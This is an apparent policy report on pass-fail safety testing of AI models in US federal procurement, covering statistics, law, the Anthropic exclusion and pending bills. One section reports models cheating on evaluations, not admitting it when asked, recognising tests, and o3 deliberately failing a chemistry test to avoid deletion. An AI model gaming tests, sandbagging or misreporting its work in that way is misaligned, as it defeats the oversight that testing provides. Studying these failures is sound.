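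This test would be useful as a warning. Officials who looked closely at the 13 or 14 models that failed would find four of the five dangerous ones without examining the other 86. But if the test alone decided which models were allowed, it would bar nine or ten safe models and clear a dangerous one.

Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table adds a lenient mark and a strict one. At the lenient mark, the test catches 60 percent of dangerous models and fails 2 percent of safe ones. At the strict mark, it catches 95 percent of dangerous models but fails 30 percent of safe ones.

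| Pass mark | Dangerous models that fail | Safe models that fail | Share of failures that are dangerous | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 | 1.9 | 61% | 2 |
| Original | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Strict | 4.75 | 28.5 | 14% | 0.25 |

Moving from the lenient pass mark to the original one bars seven or eight additional safe models to catch one more dangerous model. Moving from the original mark to the strict one bars about 25 additional safe models for each further dangerous model caught. That might be justified if the test controlled release to the public, where one dangerous model could do enormous harm. It is harder to defend for a purchasing rule, because the dangerous model would stay on sale to everyone else while agencies lost access to many good products.

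The results also depend on how many models are dangerous. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, the original test would fail 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. Two-thirds of the models it failed would be dangerous, but four dangerous models would pass. To measure a real test's error rates, testers would need models whose danger they already knew, and for catastrophic risks they have very few. Researchers can train a flaw into a model and see whether a test finds it, but a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.

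### How precisely testers can measure a model

In the earlier gate example, the first model's 70 percent was clearly below the 95 percent pass mark. The repaired model's 97 percent is less conclusive. If testers made 100 attempts and three succeeded, the true share of attacks stopped could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. With 1,000 attempts and the same score, the range would narrow to roughly 95.7 to 98 percent. Safeguards that actually stopped only 93 percent of attacks would pass a test of 100 attempts about 29 percent of the time.

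The government could require the low end of the range to be above 95 percent for a model to pass, but in a test of 100 attempts, the safeguards would have to stop every one. These figures also assume that one attempt does not affect the next. An attacker who found a reliable way past the safeguards could keep using it, so even safeguards that scored 97 percent might give little protection.

Evaluators do not always report this kind of uncertainty. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST says that some benchmark results appear without error bars and that many evaluations lack a relevant baseline, such as human performance. According to Executive Gov, NIST distinguishes in another publication between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, which may differ. A pass-fail test would use the first figure to make a decision that depends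 on the second. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing "are only beginning to emerge".

A benchmark score also does not show how much a model would help a person do harm, which testers call *uplift*. They can measure uplift by giving the model to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's results with those of a group working without it. On November 24, 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft practices for such studies, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments are open until February 22, 2027, so an agency that based a pass mark on uplift now would be using methods that NIST has not settled.

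Uplift studies can also require many participants. If 10 percent of novices can complete a task alone and 20 percent can with the model's help, a study would need about 200 people in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Recruiting and supervising 400 people within a 30-day access window would be difficult.

Automated benchmarks are faster. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI to help agencies judge the risk from models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A common benchmark makes it easier to compare models, but someone would still have to show which scores indicate a real danger.

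A pass mark that sets a maximum for dangerous skills also requires tasks hard enough to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Mythos 5 before the model's release and could not establish that limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends among earlier models and information from Anthropic. An official could use that judgment under an access-only condition, but there would have been no reliable score for a pass-fail condition that required a result below a set maximum.

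### Models that cheat or recognize a test

CAISI has found models cheating in its own tests. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, who work at the center, described using an AI tool to search records of past evaluations. Some models had found answers online, and others had exploited flaws in automatic scoring. On CAISI's internal version of a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, at least 4.8 percent of the records contained a success that came from cheating. The figure was 0.3 percent or less on both a cyber skills benchmark and a coding benchmark.

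On a test of dangerous skills, cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which could make a safe model fail. A difference of five percentage points would matter if the model was near the pass mark. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in tasks, giving models clear rules and reviewing the records. But reading every record by hand can take too long, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss behavior as infrequent as cheating.

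Newer models also try to cheat. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that "every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat" in its cyber tests, according to CyberScoop. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not reliably admit the behavior when asked, which suggests that testers cannot rely on a model's own account of how it got an answer. The British result concerns attempts, so it does not contradict the low rates of successful cheating that CAISI found.

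A model can also score below its actual ability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can reliably tell records of tests from records of real use, and that some change their behavior accordingly. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test but deliberately failed it after reading a note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

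A pass-fail test for dangerous skills would likewise penalize high scores. One experiment does not show how often models deliberately underperform in CAISI's tests, but this error is especially serious because it lets dangerous models pass. More attempts would not fix it, because they only average out luck, and a model that underperforms every time will keep getting the same misleading score.

Developers and evaluators know about the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 from early in the year, agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low but asked for more work on evaluation awareness. METR was confident partly because the public was already using Opus 4.6, and that kind of evidence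 would not be available for a test before release.

### What METR's reviews of Anthropic show

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

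Under an access-only condition, an official could use this review as it stands and keep buying the model, limit sensitive uses and ask Anthropic for better evidence. Under a pass-fail condition, the official would have to turn the review into a pass or a fail, and the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. The model would pass if the government had to show that it was dangerous, but it might well fail if Anthropic had to show that it was safe, even though the reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low.

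The problem will probably get worse as models improve. If limited abilities are the main reason to think a model is safe, that reason weakens with each more capable release. A decision to pass the model would then depend more on evidence about its safeguards and behavior, which was the weaker part of Anthropic's case.

Even with better access, a reviewer can agree with a company about the risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR reviewed another part of the August report after Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

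In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. METR also reported that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. If a pass-fail condition relied on evidence like this, rival bidders and the public could not check most of the reasons for a decision.

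These reviews concern risks that are unusually hard to measure. CAISI focuses on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, for which testers can at least give a model a specific task. METR's doubts therefore count most against a pass-fail test that certifies a model as aligned, and much less against one that checks whether safeguards block a known type of attack.

Some people who accept the limits of testing still want agencies to use it to make decisions. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) wrote for Apollo Research that they knew of no test that could guarantee a model would behave as intended. They compared testing to a background check, which looks for warning signs. But they wanted defense and intelligence agencies to state in advance the results they expected and compare each model with them. The Defense Department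 had already hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025 to develop prototypes under flexible agreements outside the usual purchasing rules. Under the proposal, a developer would have to meet the expected results before it could win a follow-on production agreement.

Apollo designs such tests, so it has an interest in their wider use, but the comparison to a background check is a good argument for a modest pass-fail requirement. An employer can reject an applicant with a record of fraud without believing that every other applicant is honest. Similarly, an agency could bar a model whose safeguards stopped only 70 percent of attacks without treating a model that stopped 97 percent as safe. Pistillo and Stix would also start a new model on low-stakes work with unclassified information and gradually give it more sensitive tasks, so that a mistaken pass would do less harm.

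### When a dangerous skill is also useful

The error-rate example divides models into dangerous and safe, but a model that scores high on a cyber test does not clearly belong in either group. The hacking skill that makes it dangerous when anyone can buy it also makes it valuable to a defense agency, so a high score can be a reason to either exclude the model or buy it.

Executive Order 14409 uses a high cyber score to decide which models the government should see early. An agency that used the same threshold as a pass-fail limit would therefore ban the models the order selects for early access.

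Testers can avoid some of this confusion by scoring abilities and safeguards separately. Suppose one model can exploit 80 percent of the flaws in a test network, but its safeguards stop 97 percent of attempts at misuse. Another can exploit only 30 percent of the flaws, and its safeguards stop 85 percent of attempts. A cap of 50 percent on the ability score would exclude the first model, while a minimum of 95 percent on the safeguard score would exclude the second.

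Neither rule suits every buyer. An office that lets thousands of employees use a model would care about its safeguards. A small cyber-defense team might want the first model with reduced safeguards, on a closed network, and would care more about whether the model stayed within its assigned task. A single government-wide pass mark would probably be wrong for one of them. Separate pass marks for particular uses would be more accurate, but CAISI would have to develop and run more tests.

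### Who sets the mark and who checks it

The NSA director both sets the order's cyber threshold and applies it, which the Federation of American Scientists called "a concentration of authority with no outside validation" in October 2026. The threshold is also secret, which makes the problem worse, and a barred developer might challenge it in court.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a security center run by the nonprofit MITRE. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers.

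The assessors would be less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centers that the federation names. An assessor might readily report a technical mistake but hesitate to tell its sponsor that the threshold was wrong.

A second assessor could still greatly reduce errors. Suppose another team with the same error rates retests every model that fails in the original example, and the government bars only those that fail twice. The number of safe models barred falls from 9.5 to about one, and the number of dangerous models barred falls from 4 to 3.2. If both teams instead test every model and the government bars any that fails either test, it bars 4.8 of the 5 dangerous models but also 18 safe ones.

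This works only if the two teams make unrelated mistakes. If they use the same questions, or a model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test, the second team may repeat the first team's error. The same calculation shows a risk in retests, because a developer that resubmitted a dangerous model without repairing it would have another chance to pass by luck.

CAISI has little money for duplicate tests, which would also lengthen the queue. NIST's web page for the center doesn't give its budget or staff size, but the Associated Press reported a budget of $10 million a year. That would come to $500,000 for each of 20 models if the center did nothing else. An uplift study that paid 400 people $1,000 each would use $400,000 of that to test one model for one danger.

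In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would normally have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

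## What agencies may lawfully require, and how a developer could challenge a failure

An agency needs legal authority to put a test in a contract, however good the test is, and a developer whose model fails can ask for a review. The government can more easily justify refusing to buy a model that failed its test than demanding to examine models it is not buying. But a pass-fail condition gives developers more to challenge than an access-only one, because they can lose a sale by failing.

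### The president's power over contract terms

A single agency needs no special power to set a standard for what it buys. Purchasing law requires agencies to describe their needs and open the work to competition, and it allows restrictive requirements only as far as those needs or another law justify them. A rule for the whole government usually comes from the president, who relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The Act lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" for federal purchasing and property.

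In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read that power broadly. President Jimmy Carter had issued voluntary wage and price guidelines to slow inflation, but he required companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they followed them. The court upheld the requirement. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" with economy and efficiency because companies that held down wages and prices would probably charge the government less. The guidelines applied to a company's pay and prices even outside its federal work. The judges warned, however, that they were not writing the president "a blank check".

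Courts were less deferential to President Joe Biden's 2021 order, which led agencies to require that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, making federal contracts cheaper and more reliable. In *Georgia v. President* (2022), the 11th Circuit held that the mandate probably exceeded the president's power. It did not treat the Act's statement of purpose as a separate grant of authority. It read the purchasing laws as letting agencies set standards for the particular goods and services they want, not regulate the health of every supplier's workforce. The court blocked enforcement only against the states and the trade group that had sued.

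Two other appeals courts ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2023 but vacated that decision as moot after Biden revoked the order. Appeals courts then split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors, with two upholding it and one rejecting it. Whether courts uphold a testing condition might therefore depend on where a contractor sues.

### How the two rules fare

A rule against buying models that fail a test resembles the product standards that the 11th Circuit thought agencies could set. The rule is clearly linked to economy and efficiency if the model leaks files or follows instructions hidden in a web page, because the agency would be paying for a product that does its job badly.

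The government's case is weaker if the model fails because it can help an amateur attack a water utility. Such a model may work well for the agency and mostly endanger other people. The government could argue that some attacks would hit its own networks and raise its costs. Carter's argument about inflation was about as indirect, so a court that followed *Kahn* might accept this one, but a court that followed *Georgia* could reasonably ask for a closer connection.

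Barring a developer from all awards is harder to justify than barring only the failed model, because the agency would also be rejecting any older model that had passed. The government would have to show that the failure revealed a problem with the company's work in general.

An access-only condition has milder consequences, but it can cover much more of a developer's business. If it applies only to models that agencies will use under the contract, it is clearly connected to the purchase. The wider clause described earlier also covers every more capable model that the developer plans to sell to anyone else, including models that no agency has asked for. Like the vaccine mandate, that clause would use a contract to govern a company's conduct outside it.

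The government could reasonably reply that agencies often adopt commercial models soon after launch, so early testing could spare them from having to remove one later. It could also point out that Carter's guidelines applied to a company's private business. But neither point justifies delaying the commercial launch, because CAISI could test the model after the launch and before federal staff used it. A drafter who wanted to avoid a lawsuit would limit the clause to models that agencies might receive and would not restrict the launch date. That would give up much of the early warning that supporters of access want.

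Agencies usually must publish a purchasing rule for public comment if it would impose significant costs on contractors. The rules for commercial products favor terms that private buyers customarily use, and few private buyers ask to test a supplier's unreleased products.

### Testing without a contract

The government would have a weaker legal position if it ordered developers to submit models without offering to buy anything. Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would support such an order and found none they trusted. They thought courts would probably reject the use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934, since either law would have to be stretched to cover it.

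Ball and Frazier spent longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had used in 2023 to require AI testing. Title I lets the president put defense contracts ahead of a company's other work, and Title III supports the production of critical goods. Title VII lets officials gather information from industry, which usually means taking testimony or inspecting books, records and property to find weak points in supply chains. They concluded that handing over a model did not fit neatly into any of these powers, especially if the model had little connection to a specific defense effort.

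Ball and Frazier's argument concerns orders that a developer must obey, so it does not defeat a contract term, which a developer can refuse by giving up the sale. It still matters when a clause covers far more than the purchase, because a court may then suspect the government of using contracts to get what it could not order directly. They wrote before the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but the power to restrict exports does not create a general duty to submit unreleased models for testing.

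### Protesting a failed result

A developer that loses a contract because of a test can file a *bid protest*, a complaint that an agency broke the purchasing rules. The developer can file with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or with the Court of Federal Claims. GAO normally decides within 100 days. If the developer files quickly enough, the agency generally has to delay the award or stop work under it, unless it finds an urgent reason to continue. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always follow its recommendations.

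A bidder that objects to the pass mark itself must protest before bids are due. In the gate example, the developer would have to argue by then that 95 percent was stricter than the agency needed, perhaps before CAISI had tested its model. Once it had the 70 percent result, it could argue only that officials had applied the mark wrongly, for instance by testing a rival's model with easier attacks. If the developer protested on day 25, GAO might not decide until day 125, 80 days after the repaired model passed its retest. A successful protest usually leads to a new evaluation and does not guarantee the contract.

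A developer that narrowly failed would have a better argument, because the failure could be due to chance. A model whose safeguards stop 96 percent of attacks on average would still miss a 95 percent mark about 21 percent of the time in a test of 100 independent attempts. But GAO and the courts usually defer to an agency's reasonable technical judgment, so this argument alone might not win the case, particularly if the solicitation had stated the number of attempts.

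Developers that sell through resellers may not be able to protest, since only an actual or prospective bidder can. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, applied that rule to Percipient.ai, which had tried to challenge an intelligence agency for not using its software under another company's contract. A developer that sells through a reseller would have to persuade the reseller to protest. A use bar is even harder to protest, because the agency is managing a contract it has already signed. The developer could claim money if the bar breached that contract, but GSA's new clause lets the government stop using a model at any time.

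A contracting officer might instead cite the failure in finding the developer unfit to perform. The developer could challenge that responsibility determination, although reviewers give officers wide discretion here as well. The officer would need to explain what one model's score showed about the company. Tillipman thinks an officer may consider whether a developer takes part in testing if participation bears on the developer's capability, operational controls, security or performance. Her reasoning applies better to a developer that refuses access than to one whose model scores poorly. An officer who finds a small business unfit must refer the question to the Small Business Administration, which can overrule the finding.

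### When a failure becomes a ban

The government can formally debar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, after giving it notice and a chance to respond. If agencies shut a company out without that process, the company can claim *de facto debarment*. The leading case is *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). Military contracting officers had turned down a milk supplier because of doubts about its integrity, and the supplier learned of the accusation only after losing the work. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have promptly told the company about the accusation and let it respond.

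Losing one contract is generally not enough for such a claim. The company has to show that agencies have shut it out of federal work more broadly. A bar on one model would rarely qualify, because the developer could still sell its other models. A rule that made the whole developer ineligible, as the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to propose, would be more vulnerable to challenge. A CAISI result that led every agency to reject the same company would also be more vulnerable, even if no official had ordered a ban.

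The government could answer most of these claims by publishing the standard, giving written reasons and offering a retest. A bad score also harms a company's reputation less than an accusation of dishonesty does, so the developer's case would be weaker than the milk supplier's.

These remedies are much less useful if the developer cannot find out why it failed. Tillipman warns that ordinary challenges may cover the visible solicitation terms, evaluations and exclusions, "but not necessarily the underlying classified benchmark" that the NSA uses to designate covered frontier models. The June executive order creates no right that a developer can enforce in court, and the NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asks for a determination.

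*Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 national security case, suggests what a court might require. The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell four wind farm projects. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence against it and had a chance to rebut it, but that the government did not have to disclose classified evidence. If an agency used the NSA's threshold as a pass mark, the unclassified file might contain little more than the result. Tillipman would publish the common methodology but keep test questions and attack methods secret and put the classified threat information in a confidential annex. A developer could then at least argue that officials had not followed the methodology.

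### The exclusion of Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government excluded the company without a safety test. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by February 27. The company refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

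Hegseth relied on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security". In the other case, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

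The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile actors, but the majority held that a supplier's motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA, a technology trade group, objects that the ruling lets officials treat open and ordinary license terms as a security threat.

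An agency could try to use the same law against a model that failed a test. The law would fit best if the test showed that outsiders could easily take control of the agency's own copy. It would fit less well if the model helps criminals attack somebody else's systems, because the definition concerns interference with the product the agency uses. The agency head would also have to find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". That finding would be hard to defend if staff could stay on an older model.

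The law normally requires officials to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but they can delay both if the need is urgent. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the case. The majority held that Anthropic had received due process because the department notified it promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. A developer whose model failed testing might therefore have to contest the decision after agencies had removed the model.

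The majority's reasoning on free speech would help an agency defend an access-only condition. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. An agency could say the same about a developer that refused to sign an access clause. The decision also creates a risk for a developer repairing a failed model. If the repair makes the model refuse more requests, and some of those refusals block lawful government work, officials could treat the repair as a supply chain problem.

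Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to do so, because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The panel's ruling stands unless the full court sets it aside.

### What Congress is considering

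Congress could settle most questions about agencies' authority by writing a testing condition into law. Tillipman points to Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that they met the standard, and many private buyers later asked for the same documents. The main AI proposals in Congress in late 2026 rely more on voluntary testing, audits and reports.

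| Proposal | Access or information | What follows from a problem | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Voluntary testing agreements with CAISI | CAISI gets no power to enforce anything | A House committee advanced it in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Independent audits, model cards and risk frameworks | Developers report serious incidents | Introduced in July; awaiting a committee markup in late August |
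| Senate bill on Pentagon AI contractors | Regular reports from large suppliers | Suppliers report incidents and flaws by fixed deadlines | Proposed by early October |
| Defense authorization, House subcommittee text | Reporting on AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Pentagon | New approval and testing policy for AI that influences the use of force | Both chambers advanced versions; a new text is dated December 8 |

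H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the center set up voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified testing. The center could publish its evaluations but would have no regulatory or enforcement authority. The amendment would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's reported budget, and the section would expire after five years.

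The substitute also bars any government from using information a developer provides "to regulate an activity" of that developer related to the information. The text does not define "regulate". If an agency refused to buy a model because of such information, the developer might call that regulation, while the agency would say it was only choosing what to buy. The text also protects information that developers share with the center, which may not include results the center's own testers produce. Congress would need to clarify both points if it wanted agencies to use the results in purchasing.

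The FRONTIER Act would apply whether or not a developer sells to the government. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its requirements would depend on a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents describing a model). Auditors would get a closer look at the developer's work, but the sponsors' summary lists no minimum test score that a model must reach. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September markup and new language on containing models during testing. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

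The Senate bill is closer to a contract condition. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The companies would have to report who can access their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and any worrying model behavior, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material flaw.

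These duties would give the Pentagon much of the information that testers cannot get from a model alone, but not a right to test the model before release. Hiding a flaw could get a developer into more trouble than the flaw itself because, as Tillipman notes, contractors can face claims under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, when a material certification is false.

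The annual defense authorization act is the most likely of the four to become law, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. In May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for getting new models onto Pentagon platforms quickly. It would also require the department to update its rules on approving, testing and revalidating AI that influences decisions to use force. Those rules could keep a system out of use, but the department would write the standard, and it would apply only to certain military uses.

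*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated December 8, did not yet have a bill number. It has sections on the deputy directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office and on a pilot program for securing the data in AI systems. The AI provisions from May may have changed in the negotiations.

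## Whether testing makes the government liable or implies approval

A developer whose model fails a test may sue to win back a sale. People harmed by a tested model may also sue, and a court may then ask what the government knew and had promised to do.

People use "liability" for four worries about government testing. Victims might win damages from the government. The developer might use the test as a defense when victims sue it. Customers might mistake the test for official approval. And the public might blame officials, whether or not anyone goes to court. A pass-fail condition adds more to the risk of damages than an access-only condition does, because it sets a fixed rule that officials can break, and it makes the test look more like approval. An access-only condition exposes officials to blame for knowing of a danger and doing nothing. Neither condition gives the developer much of a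 defense, though passing a test is better evidence of care than just having been tested.

### Suing the government

Until 1946, people injured by a federal employee's carelessness usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private law to compensate them. Congress considered more than 1,700 such bills in 1939 and 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. The 1946 act lets victims sue the United States if a private person would be liable under state law for the same conduct. A judge hears the case without a jury, and the employee is not personally liable.

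The act's most important exception here covers *discretionary functions*. It protects an official's decision, even a bad one, if the official had a real choice and the choice involved public policy, such as how to spend a limited budget.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 that killed most of the passengers. Their families argued that the government should never have certified the aircraft, because its waste bin could not contain a fire as the rules required. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers and only spot-checked manufacturers' work, and the record did not show that anyone from the agency had inspected the bin. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. It reasoned that the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it", and that deciding how much to check with a small staff was a policy choice.

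The ruling also covered a small plane whose cabin heater caught fire in midair. The owner had bought the plane partly because the FAA had certified the heater, but recovered nothing. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court extended the government's protection from liability to an inspector's certification of an individual aircraft.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a two-month-old boy caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralyzed. The law forbade officials to license a vaccine until they had received the manufacturer's test data, examined the product and determined that it met the safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the discretionary function exception would not protect the government if officials had skipped one of these steps or licensed a vaccine they knew had failed, because the law gave them no discretion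 to do either.

The boy's family also sued over the release of the batch that contained his dose. No regulation required the agency to check each batch, but the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of blocking every batch that failed, and had then knowingly released a failed batch. The Court let that claim go ahead too. An agency can therefore lose its protection by breaking a strict rule of its own.

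Another exception bars claims that arise from misrepresentation, the usual complaint of someone who relied on an official's word. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a couple who overpaid for a house after a careless federal appraisal could not recover damages from the government. Private certifiers have less protection. In 1969, a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal.

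A company that bought an AI model because the government had tested it would probably be in the same position as the couple with the house, so implied approval is a weak basis for damages, at least for financial losses. People with physical injuries might do better. The appeals court in *Varig* thought the families' complaint was about a careless inspection, not a false statement, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that point.

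### What a detailed pass mark changes

Like the FAA in *Varig*, CAISI has a small staff and has to choose which dangers to look for. An access-only clause also leaves officials free to decide what to do with the findings. The discretionary function exception would protect the government from liability for nearly all of those decisions.

Suppose a regulation instead prohibits agencies from buying a model unless its safeguards stop at least 95 percent of attacks in a CAISI test. The government's protection from liability would then depend on what went wrong.

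| What went wrong | Whether the exception protects the government |
|---|---|
| The rule's authors covered cyberattacks and left out chemical weapons | Very probably |
| An agency bought the model without the required test | Probably not |
| An agency bought the model despite a 70 percent result | Probably not, unless the rule allowed a waiver |
| CAISI used attacks that were too easy, so the model passed | Only if the choice of attacks involved a policy judgment |

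In *Berkovitz*, the Court did not decide whether the government could be liable for the kind of mistake in the last row. The family said that checking the vaccine meant applying objective scientific standards, the government said it took considerable policy judgment, and the Court sent the dispute back to the trial judge. In later litigation over the same vaccine, an appeals court held the government liable in 1993 because officials had approved vaccine that did not meet the regulation. AI testers would need little judgment to run a fixed list of 1,000 attacks and score them by a set rule, but a great deal to decide whether a system meets a requirement that risk be "acceptable."

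The features that make a pass mark fair to bidders also make the government easier to sue. A drafter could restore much of the government's protection from lawsuits by writing that agencies "may" reject a model that fails, or by letting a senior official waive the rule for policy reasons. Either change would also make the testing requirement easier to get around.

The government sometimes loses lawsuits because it skipped a required procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes how the state sued over oil pipeline protests in 2016 and 2017, accusing the Army Corps of Engineers of failing to administer federal land properly. In April 2025 the judge awarded the state nearly $28 million after finding that the Corps had bypassed its own mandatory permit process for the protesters' camps.

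Even if an agency broke the rule, a victim could win only by also showing that state law imposed a duty on the government and that the breach caused the harm. A purchasing gate does not keep a model off the market, so criminals could still buy a copy from the developer and use it to attack a water utility even if every agency followed the rule. The causal link is much stronger if outsiders take control of an agency's own copy and do the damage with it. Most of the added risk of damages therefore comes from models that agencies run themselves, and an agency can avoid that risk by following its own rule.

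Moving the tests outside the government would change who could be sued. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to assess models, and the Tort Claims Act does not make the government liable for the mistakes of independent contractors. Victims might sue the research center instead. A center would probably want insurance or a promise that the government would cover its losses, and either would add to the cost of testing.

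### Whether a test protects the developer

A contractor can sometimes defend itself by arguing that it built what the government ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter copilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outward against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not.

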